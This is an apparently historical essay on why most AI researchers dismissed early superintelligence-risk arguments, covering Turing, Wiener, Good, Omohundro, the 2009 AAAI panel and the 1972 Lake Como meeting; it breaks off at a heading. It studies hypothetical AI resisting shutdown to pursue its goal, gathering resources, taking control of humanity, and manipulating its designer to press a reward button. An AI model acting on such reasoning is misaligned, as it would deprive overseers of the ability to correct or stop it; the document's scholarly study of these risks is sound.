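# Why most AI researchers set aside early arguments about superintelligence risk, and what that cost

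## The early arguments and the response they got

Superintelligence usually means a machine that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. From the mid-twentieth century, a handful of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued that people might lose control of such a machine, with catastrophic results. Most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) paid little attention to these arguments, and the subject became mainstream only in the 2010s and early 2020s.

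The early risk arguments are the versions from before about 2015. The gravest outcome they describe is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. They usually start from a lesser milestone, human-level AI: a machine that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. (Surveys define that milestone in differing ways, so forecasts of it do not always compare.)

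### The argument in four steps

Nobody set the whole argument down at the start. Its parts came from different people over some sixty years. Put together, they run like this:

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. Such a machine could improve itself, or design better machines, until the result is a superintelligence.
3. The goals of a superintelligence need not be ours.
4. Almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown and to gather resources.

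If all four hold, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have both a motive and the ability to stop people from correcting it.

The claim that machines can match people assumes that thinking is a kind of computation that a suitable program could carry out. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, offered this as a conjecture. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, quotes his 1950 remark that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. A year later he assumed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage people should expect them to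 take control, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

People disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. One writer on the Oxford University Press blog (2018) takes the mention of Butler as a sign of irony, and points out that Turing compared the threat with the chance that pigs or rats might supersede us.

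I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the step about self-improvement in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this chain an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012) traced the idea's origins and found that the computing pioneer John von Neumann had come very close to it in 1949. Von Neumann thought that above a critical level of complexity, automata could build automata more complex than themselves.

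An intelligence explosion follows from Good's definition only if each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability, the improvements slow down and stop. Good made a rough guess that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible at all, doubling the spending would probably yield an ultraintelligent one.

Good's paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not straightforwardly an alarmist either. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's best-known sentence, about the last invention that man need ever make, often omit its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

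The claim about goals is now called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated it, with some caveats, as the view that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis assumes that intelligence means skill at finding means to ends. Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is right and act on it will reject the thesis. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible, so an argument for a real danger needs the further premise that designers will find it hard to give a machine the goal they intend.

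Norbert Wiener had made that case half a century earlier. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. It also describes a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and sacrifice the nation. Researchers now call this the problem of alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

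Wiener's version of the argument requires only that a machine be fast, not that it be superintelligent or undergo an intelligence explosion. People who could eventually understand everything a machine does might still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, added the step about shutdown. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, he identified several "drives", his term for tendencies that will appear in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". In his March 2008 conference talk, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (transcript in Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The robot can't play chess when it is off, so, judged by that goal, shutdown is about the worst thing that can happen.

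The reasoning rests on expected utility, the standard model of rational choice in economics. An agent gives each possible outcome $o$ a value $U(o)$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Let $U$ count chess games won. Suppose that the robot would win $N$ more games if it stayed on, that resisting shutdown works with probability $p$, and that the effort of resisting loses it $c$ games. Giving in wins it no more games, so resisting is the better choice whenever $pN > c$. The same reasoning holds if $U$ counts bottles or theorems instead. Similar reasoning favours acquiring more energy, matter and computing time, and protecting the goal from change, because a robot that people had converted to checkers would win fewer games of chess. Agents with very different goals will therefore tend to seek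 the same means, a pattern to which Bostrom gave its present name, instrumental convergence.

Omohundro argued that a machine would calculate like this because an agent whose choices do not fit the model wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles forever. He argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would find such flaws and remove them. This assumes that the machine chooses actions by their long-run consequences, that it understands people can turn it off, and that its designers have built in nothing that outweighs the tendency. Omohundro did not think that simply prohibiting self-modification would work, since a capable system would treat any barrier to it as another problem to solve.

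### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Wiener's article appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960. He opened by attacking what he took to be the popular view, that a machine can produce only what has been put into it. His main evidence was IBM's checkers programs, which learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that they had escaped their maker's "completely effective control".

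Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had pioneered that kind of program, answered in *Science* on 16 September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that believing otherwise required believing in magic or holding that the human will is an illusion.

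The two men agreed on more than the tone suggests. Like Samuel, Wiener did not think machines had a will. He compared them to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly the wish a person makes. They disagreed about whether a machine stays under control if it only follows its instructions. Samuel thought it does, but Wiener thought that following instructions exactly was the source of the trouble. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also the sort of thing Omohundro later worried about, such as the chess robot's resistance to being shut down.

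Samuel held his position for two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) began by calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964) reported his reasoning more fully in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long feature for *Fortune*. Samuel expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines, similar to Good's chain of improvement. But he argued that people would first have to show the machine how to do this, and that the understanding they needed for that would keep them in control. He allowed one theoretical exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

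Others in Burck's article made much bolder predictions about machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, expected a program that could do practically everything a human brain can. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that within thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. So in 1964, some prominent AI researchers believed that machines could match humans. Burck presented these men as optimists and reported no warning from any of them.

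Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that events had left his fears largely unjustified. That was a fair assessment as of 1981, but Wiener had warned about what would happen as machines became more capable, and two decades of experience with fairly weak machines could not show whether he was right.

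### Four degrees of neglect

People who complain that the field neglected these arguments can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate them.

Sometimes researchers never heard the argument. In 1949 Wiener drafted an essay for *The New York Times* that already used the genie and the monkey's paw. The editor asked him to combine his two drafts, Wiener declined, and the essay stayed in an archive, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. Good's later change of mind reached even fewer people. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that "survival" in his famous opening should perhaps read "extinction". Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died.

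An argument was *heard and passed over* when researchers knew about it and did nothing with it. Good based his 1965 paper partly on a talk he gave to the AI sessions of an engineering conference in January 1963, according to the acknowledgement reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In 1970 he hoped for a thorough discussion within ten years. None came, according to contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many advocates of the argument write. Researchers who met at Lake Como in 1972 named risks but, as Powell (2023) found, put off acting on them.

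An argument was *dismissed in a sentence* when someone publicly rejected it without addressing any of its steps, as in Samuel's remark about paranoia. It was *answered in detail* when a critic gave reasons against a particular step. Among the early responses, Samuel's 1960 reply comes closest to this.

The field's "silence" mostly means that researchers passed over the arguments or dismissed them briefly. Ignorance cannot explain much of this, at least among leading researchers, because newspapers covered Wiener's warnings. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, and he answered that there was "definitely" such a danger unless people took a realistic attitude.

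Engagement increased after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the subject as moving into the mainstream by 2016.

| Year | Warning | Author | Where | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Machines will outstrip us and take control | Turing | BBC radio | Panel discussion; later readers disagree about the irony |
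| 1960 | Fast, literal-minded machines may escape control | Wiener | *Science* | Samuel replies in *Science* four months later |
| 1965 | An intelligence explosion, with control uncertain | Good | *Advances in Computers* | Good is still hoping for a discussion in 1970 |
| 1972 | Machine intelligence carries social risks | McCarthy, Michie and others | Lake Como conference | Participants postpone action, as Powell found |
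| 1993 | Superhuman machines will end the human era | Vinge | NASA symposium | Advocates adopt his term "singularity" |
| 2000 | New technologies may perfect "extreme evil" | Joy | *Wired* | Oxford University Press essayist likens it to fears Turing mocked |
| 2008 | Most goals lead to self-protection | Omohundro | First AGI conference | Bostrom develops the idea in 2012 |
| 2010 | The intelligence explosion deserves serious analysis | Chalmers | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | The journal prints a symposium of replies |
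| 2014 | Creating AI might be the last thing humans do | Hawking, Russell and others | British and American newspapers | The same essayist makes the same comparison |
| 2014 | Superintelligence may escape control | Bostrom | *Superintelligence* (book) | Brundage calls it a must-read |
| 2016 | Learning systems can cause accidents | Amodei, Olah and colleagues | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Safety research gains ground |
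| 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | Hinton, Bengio and others | Center for AI Safety statement | LeCun and others dispute it |

There are three competing explanations for why most AI researchers set these arguments aside before 2014, although the main American AI society did convene a panel on such worries in 2009. The first is that researchers were right to filter them out, because attention is limited, every field dismisses most claims without detailed study, and these claims were speculative enough to deserve it. The second is that incentives and concern for status kept researchers away, whether through motivated reasoning (reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true) or through pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do. The third is that the arguments came in a form, and from people, that researchers could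 not take seriously.

Some of the best evidence for choosing among explanations of why most researchers set the arguments aside comes from researchers who publicly moved from dismissing the risk to taking it seriously. How much harm the neglect did depends on what would have happened if researchers had engaged with the arguments earlier.

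## The case that the field filtered soundly

Every research field filters out most of the claims that outsiders put to it, because finding the mistake in a bad argument can take months that researchers could spend on work more likely to produce results. The same reasoning can defend AI researchers even if the early risk arguments were right, as long as in 2009, say, those arguments looked like claims that usually turn out wrong and would have taken a long time to check.

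The early arguments about superintelligence risk resembled outsiders' claims of catastrophe, which seem to have a poor record, though nobody has counted them properly. For example, most scientists either never examined or flatly rejected Immanuel Velikovsky's theory that other planets had nearly struck the Earth in historical times, as *Some Comments on Velikovsky's Methodology* recounts, and astronomy lost nothing by it.

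Researchers also had nothing to test the arguments on. *On AI Doom* notes that Manhattan Project physicists who feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere could calculate whether it would. In 2009, AI researchers had Omohundro's account of an ideal agent but no machine remotely like one. The first example in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) is a robot that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself, and switching it off could not show researchers whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown.

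Researchers also had other uses for their time. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, pointed out in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that people were already dying because health care and transport were slow to adopt existing AI. He expected the harm from such delays to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

### Polanyi's defence of rejecting claims unexamined

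Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, thought science could not work without this kind of dismissal. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) names three criteria by which scientists judge a contribution: plausibility, scientific value and originality. He argued that journals must apply the first to keep out cranks and frauds, who would otherwise overwhelm them, and that they must often reject a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound given current knowledge.

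Polanyi's example is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* in 1947. Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it energies of up to a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could not find a fault in the experiment, but they did not believe the result or bother to repeat it. Polanyi thought they missed nothing. By this standard, a scientist's fame is not enough to make a claim credible, and AI researchers owed Wiener and Good no special hearing.

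Polanyi knew from experience that the filter makes mistakes. As a young man he proposed that a solid surface attracts gas molecules over some distance, so that they collect on it in several layers. The American chemist Irving Langmuir held that they form a single layer. Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin before experts including Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber, who thought it conflicted with what physicists knew about the forces between atoms. Around 1930 a new account of those forces removed the objection. Polanyi (1963), in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, still called the authority of scientific opinion "indispensable", even though he thought its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". His support for the filter is more convincing than that of scientists whose ideas were always welcome, because the filter had nearly ended his career.

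However, his defence fits superintelligence badly in two places. First, he admitted that scientific opinion may suppress good work "for a time", and thought that science has to accept this risk. Rejecting the adsorption theory set chemistry back some years, but chemists corrected the error when evidence arrived. If researchers wrongly reject a claim about an irreversible catastrophe, the evidence that vindicates it may be the catastrophe itself.

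Another problem is that someone has to be competent to judge what is plausible. Polanyi's answer was that each scientist can assess work close to their own, and that these overlapping areas of competence cover all of science. The early risk arguments drew on economics, philosophy and computer science, and in 2009 hardly anyone worked where the three overlap. AI researchers who found an intelligence explosion implausible were often judging it by its resemblance to science fiction, which is a crude guide. Carlini reports in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that many reasonable researchers he talks to are so put off by talk of doom that they also dismiss nearer risks that sound nothing like science fiction.

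A filter spares researchers the work of evaluating every argument in full. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes judging an argument "on its merits and not the pedigree of its proponent", but that would require the work the filter is meant to save.

### The record of failed forecasts

The founders of AI had promised human-level machines and been wrong, which gave researchers in the field another reason to distrust talk of them. Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI predictions, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

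I. J. Good's predicted dates are the most awkward for the risk arguments. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed back his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates had passed by 2009, so a sceptic could fairly say that Good, who came up with the idea of the explosion, had already been wrong twice about its timing.

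Funders noticed the disappointments. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Around 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its spending on AI. In Britain the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after a critical survey by the mathematician James Lighthill. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes the survey, replies from other scientists and several rounds of comment. Scientists could evidently answer an outsider's criticism in detail when budgets depended on it.

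Older researchers taught the lesson to younger ones. At a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of a commercial boom, Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster, an "AI Winter". By then, respectable forecasters had almost stopped predicting human-level AI. One collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three predictions of it published between 1971 and 1992.

Researchers' own account of this period was worse than the facts, though. Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that people commonly exaggerate the early hype. In a much-quoted line of 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky making the most notorious prediction, a machine with average human intelligence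 "in from three to eight years", but he denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon.

Many people at the time had sober expectations of AI. Most early papers in the field give no date for human-level AI. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that machines smart enough to start taking over were "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to face them. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that his view of computers was too static. Pierce, who said he was no expert on them, replied that he was "not at all converted".

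The funding story needs a similar correction. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the field grew steadily through the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the main computing society's special interest group on AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to slides by Haigh. According to a summary of his view by TWiT, a podcast network, funding cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, and insiders there spread the idea of a general freeze. Haigh dates the real winter to the collapse of the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and in Communications of the ACM he describes a two-decade slump afterwards. Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mainly about commercial products and had little to do with human-level AI. If both are right, forecasts of superintelligence did not cause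 the crash that hurt the field most.

A researcher in 2009 could reasonably conclude from this history of bad forecasts that experts cannot tell when human-level AI will arrive, and that nobody should trust a date. But the four-step argument contains no date, and the same history counts against a confident "not for centuries" as well as a confident "by 1978".

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", an attack on the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected little from a critic who had written a dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded, and that those who did often misrepresented it. Dreyfus sometimes overstated his case and wrote loosely about what a "digital computer" could never do, so his readers had some excuse.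 Still, the field ignored a mostly correct outsider who said progress would be slower than researchers hoped, which suggests that it was not especially biased against warnings about powerful machines.

### What a proper look would have cost

Defenders of filtering are making a claim about costs and benefits, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Let $q$ be the chance that a claim is right and $c$ the cost of examining it properly. Let $V$ be the value of catching a right claim early, provided that early work helps, and $h$ the chance that it does. A proper look pays when

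$$q\,h\,V > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V > \frac{c}{q\,h}.$$

Suppose that 1 claim in 1,000 is right, that a proper look takes 6 researcher-months, and that early work is sure to help. Then looking pays only if an early catch is worth more than 6,000 researcher-months. Put another way, a field that examined every such claim would spend 500 years of one person's working time for each one that proved right. (Six months is not a stingy allowance. Lighthill took two months to survey the whole of AI, as an outsider to it.)

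The threshold depends a great deal on the odds and on the chance that early work helps. The last column is based on a round cost of $10,000 per researcher-month.

| Chance the claim is right | Chance early work helps | Researcher-months an early catch must be worth | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | certain | 600 | $6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | certain | 6,000 | $60 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 60,000 | $600 million |
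| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 million | $60 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 60 million | $600 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 6 billion | $60 trillion |

Even the second row sets a high bar for an ordinary scientific claim. Learning about a surprising result in chemistry a little sooner would rarely be worth 500 years of work, so Polanyi's physicists were right to shrug. The number that most favours AI researchers is the chance that early work helps. They had no system to study, so they could doubt that early work would achieve much.

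The main objection to the filtering defence is that scrutiny should rise with the stakes, and the stakes here were as high as they can be. Sixty trillion dollars is roughly what the whole world produced in 2009. Human extinction would be a far greater loss than one year's output, so a proper look is worthwhile even in the bottom row of the table. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* makes a recent version of this point for people who do not think the subject worth discussing at all. It argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replied in January 2026 that the sensible starting assumption for any particular decade is that superintelligence will not arrive.

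A better defense of the field is that anyone can claim enormous stakes, as founders of doomsday cults routinely do. If large stakes were enough to justify six months of study, people with bad ideas would claim larger ones, and the field would be back to examining everything. Philosophers call an extreme case "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. A sensible person assigns the promise a lower probability $q$ as the promised value $V$ goes up. If each tenfold increase in the claimed stakes makes the claim ten times less credible, then $qV$ stays the same and the size of the stakes is no reason to examine the claim.

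That discount makes sense when someone merely asserts the stakes, but with superintelligence the stakes follow from the premises. If a machine far exceeds people at everything and wants something incompatible with their survival, the size of the loss needs no separate discount. To argue for very low odds, a critic has to doubt a particular step, such as the intelligence explosion, and explain why. People still disagree about how far this goes. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the idea that one can mark off a category of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. It attributes this idea to the proponents of treating AI as a normal technology.

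The calculation also doesn't account for who examines the arguments. Six months is a very long time for a single researcher with a thesis to finish, so ignoring the arguments was perfectly reasonable for that person. But the field needed to examine them only once. If the 3,500 SIGART members of 1978 had all worked full-time, six researcher-months would have been about one part in 7,000 of their year's effort. Scarce attention therefore justifies the choice of nearly every individual AI researcher, but it is a much weaker reason for the field not to have assigned the job to a few people.

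### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field did, in a way, assign a group to assess these concerns in 2008, when Eric Horvitz commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research. He told The New York Times that the society would sooner or later have had to make "some sort of statement or assessment", given how many people were voicing concern about intelligent machines. He also said technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture.

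Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs, on its page about the study. It was a strong group that included Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Manuela Veloso, Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng, who later likened fear of evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. None of the best-known advocates of the risk arguments, such as Omohundro, Bostrom or Vinge, is on the list. But the panel's charge mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's "singularity" by name, and its task included responding to concerns about loss of human control.

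The panel's members talked by email and phone for several months and met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The panel's August report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described the work of three subgroups.

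Two of the groups dealt with nearer-term issues. Milind Tambe's group, on disruptive advances, recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth handovers of control between machines and people. It also worried about criminals or hostile governments using AI to build malware that learns about its victims. David Waltz's group, on ethics and law, discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and what happens to people who deal with machines that display feelings they do not have.

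David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on pace and control, which reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist.

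The panelists were sceptical, but they agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Some also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and classify its possible kinds, and the chairs expected such technical work to clarify how likely and how risky each kind was. The panel saw useful work to do even without a superintelligence to test, which weakens the excuse that nobody could study the question in 2009.

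In the next paragraph of their report, however, Horvitz and Selman relayed the group's suggestion to reach out to the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", which would include "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". They did not give that rationale. The closest they came was a comparison with 1975, when biologists faced a sudden new power, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that AI researchers found disappointing. That is a decent reason to think the matter was not urgent, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence, once built, would share human goals or allow people to switch it off.

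The amount of work was modest too. AAAI's photograph of the Asilomar meeting shows 19 people. Over two days, that comes to 38 working days, or a little under two researcher-months, split among three subgroups. Even counting emails and calls, the panel may well have put less time into loss of control than the six researcher-months in the example above.

A fuller account was supposed to follow. Six panelists joined the chairs to present highlights in a one-hour session at a large AI conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), and *The New York Times* reported that a report was expected later that year. Horvitz and Selman's reprint of the interim report in a 2012 book still said that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's page about the study now has the interim report, slides from the briefing and the newspaper article, but nothing later.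 A different presidential panel did complete a report, which covered 17 topics and which AAAI published in March 2025, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

Two commentators responded to the panel's report in the 2012 book. Vinge was friendly and agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected researchers' disappointment at the field's slow progress, and warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

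Horvitz himself kept pursuing the subject. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme of studies on AI and society, which he traced to the AAAI panel. He put loss of control on its list of topics and asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" He suggested that research might either show that they were infeasible or guide efforts to prevent them. Five years earlier, the panel had proposed to reassure the public on this point before anyone had done that research.

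Nor did everyone on the panel share the comfort. In a blog post of 31 July 2009, Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, reported a conversation with McAllester, the chair of the control group. McAllester expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer improves itself and then repeats the process. He would not commit to a date, but thought that computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. (Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, disagreed, because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.)

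Someone later emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording. He personally thought that the possibility of a chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." He was not sounding an alarm, but he disagreed with the finding on which the panel's reassurance most depended, and he had chaired the subgroup that examined it. Readers could not have learned this from the interim report.

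## The case that incentives and status discouraged attention

In private, McAllester was more open to a chain reaction than his panel was in public. Some critics think AI researchers in general could see that very capable machines might be dangerous but had personal reasons to avoid the subject. Governments and companies funded AI because they expected it to be useful, so a researcher who called it dangerous put that funding at risk. After the failed forecasts of the 1960s, anyone who talked about superintelligence also risked looking like a crank. And few people want to believe that their life's work could do terrible harm.

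This explanation requires only that incentives and status slightly discouraged researchers each time the subject came up, not a conspiracy or even conscious dishonesty. Its strongest version also requires that researchers saw the risk, and the best evidence that some did comes from a 1972 meeting in Italy.

### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

Ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972, as guests of the Rockefeller Foundation, to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives in New York and London. The organiser, Donald Michie, had broken codes with I. J. Good during the war and now directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. He invited mostly friends and colleagues: John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, Alan Robinson of Syracuse,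 Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. He also invited Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well.

Nobody there could plead ignorance of the early risk arguments, because Michie had put Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine among the conference papers. He also handed out a questionnaire, once on the first day and again on the last, which asked when machines would match adult humans and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". (He later put the same questions to 67 computer scientists.)

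Green wrote up the risks the group discussed. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or give democracies new means of surveillance and coercion. Countries might also fall into "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The group also considered remedies, such as state monitoring of access to large databases, and research on programs that could understand other programs.

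They then signed a joint conclusion that contained no commitments. In it, they acknowledged that computing was having increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree".

Michie kept trying, and asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea. He tried to bring them together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time because he could not find the money and the participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh. By then his main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, the one man at the villa who did not work on computers. He had also invited an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley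 Williams to Spetsai.

### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

Powell thinks the claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate was "disingenuous", and that threats to funding and the researchers' own hopes for AI motivated it. She attributes the phrase "too early to speculate" to McCarthy, citing a 2016 book by Margaret Boden. But Boden also writes that McCarthy refused to attend, and Powell shows that he did attend, so the words may not be his.

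McCarthy set out his position in a letter he sent to Michie on 21 April 1972, which listed eleven points he planned to make at the meeting. He thought it was probably possible to write programs "more intelligent than humans in every way", but that this might take five years or five hundred because the field still lacked some fundamental discoveries. He also thought that a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer". McCarthy therefore accepted the first step of the risk argument and came close to accepting the second.

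He disagreed about goals. He thought a machine would want freedom or power only if somebody took the trouble to program in the complexity of human motivation, and that it would be easier and better to build one that tells people how to reach their own goals within set constraints. Omohundro's later example of a chess robot, which resists shutdown without any humanlike love of freedom, answers this argument.

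McCarthy also made an exception for systems that might improve themselves in ways people didn't understand, which he thought "may be dangerous". His example was a machine designed to get its designer to press a reward button, which it might do more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He judged the existing work of this kind too primitive to do harm. He favoured first working out what intelligence is and then programming it, and he expected this approach to succeed. It mostly didn't, and engineers now train neural networks on data and rewards and only partly understand the resulting systems.

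He advised waiting to set policy, because he expected that people who understood AI well enough to build it would also know much more about its consequences. They could also ask the machine what each policy would lead to. He doubted that the conference would be much use: "We may just waste each other's time."

The letter proves half of the strong version: by 1972 one of the founders of AI had seen how a machine could end up controlling its maker, and had described it fairly precisely. It does not support the other half, that he kept quiet for the sake of money or reputation, since he mentions neither. He might have written more guardedly than he would have spoken, because a copy reached the Rockefeller Foundation's files, but he volunteered the most alarming example himself. Powell is right that the founder's case for waiting depended on confident speculation about what AI would do for policy-makers.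 But that shows he was an optimist with too much faith in his own programme, and he may well have been sincere.

### The threat from Lighthill

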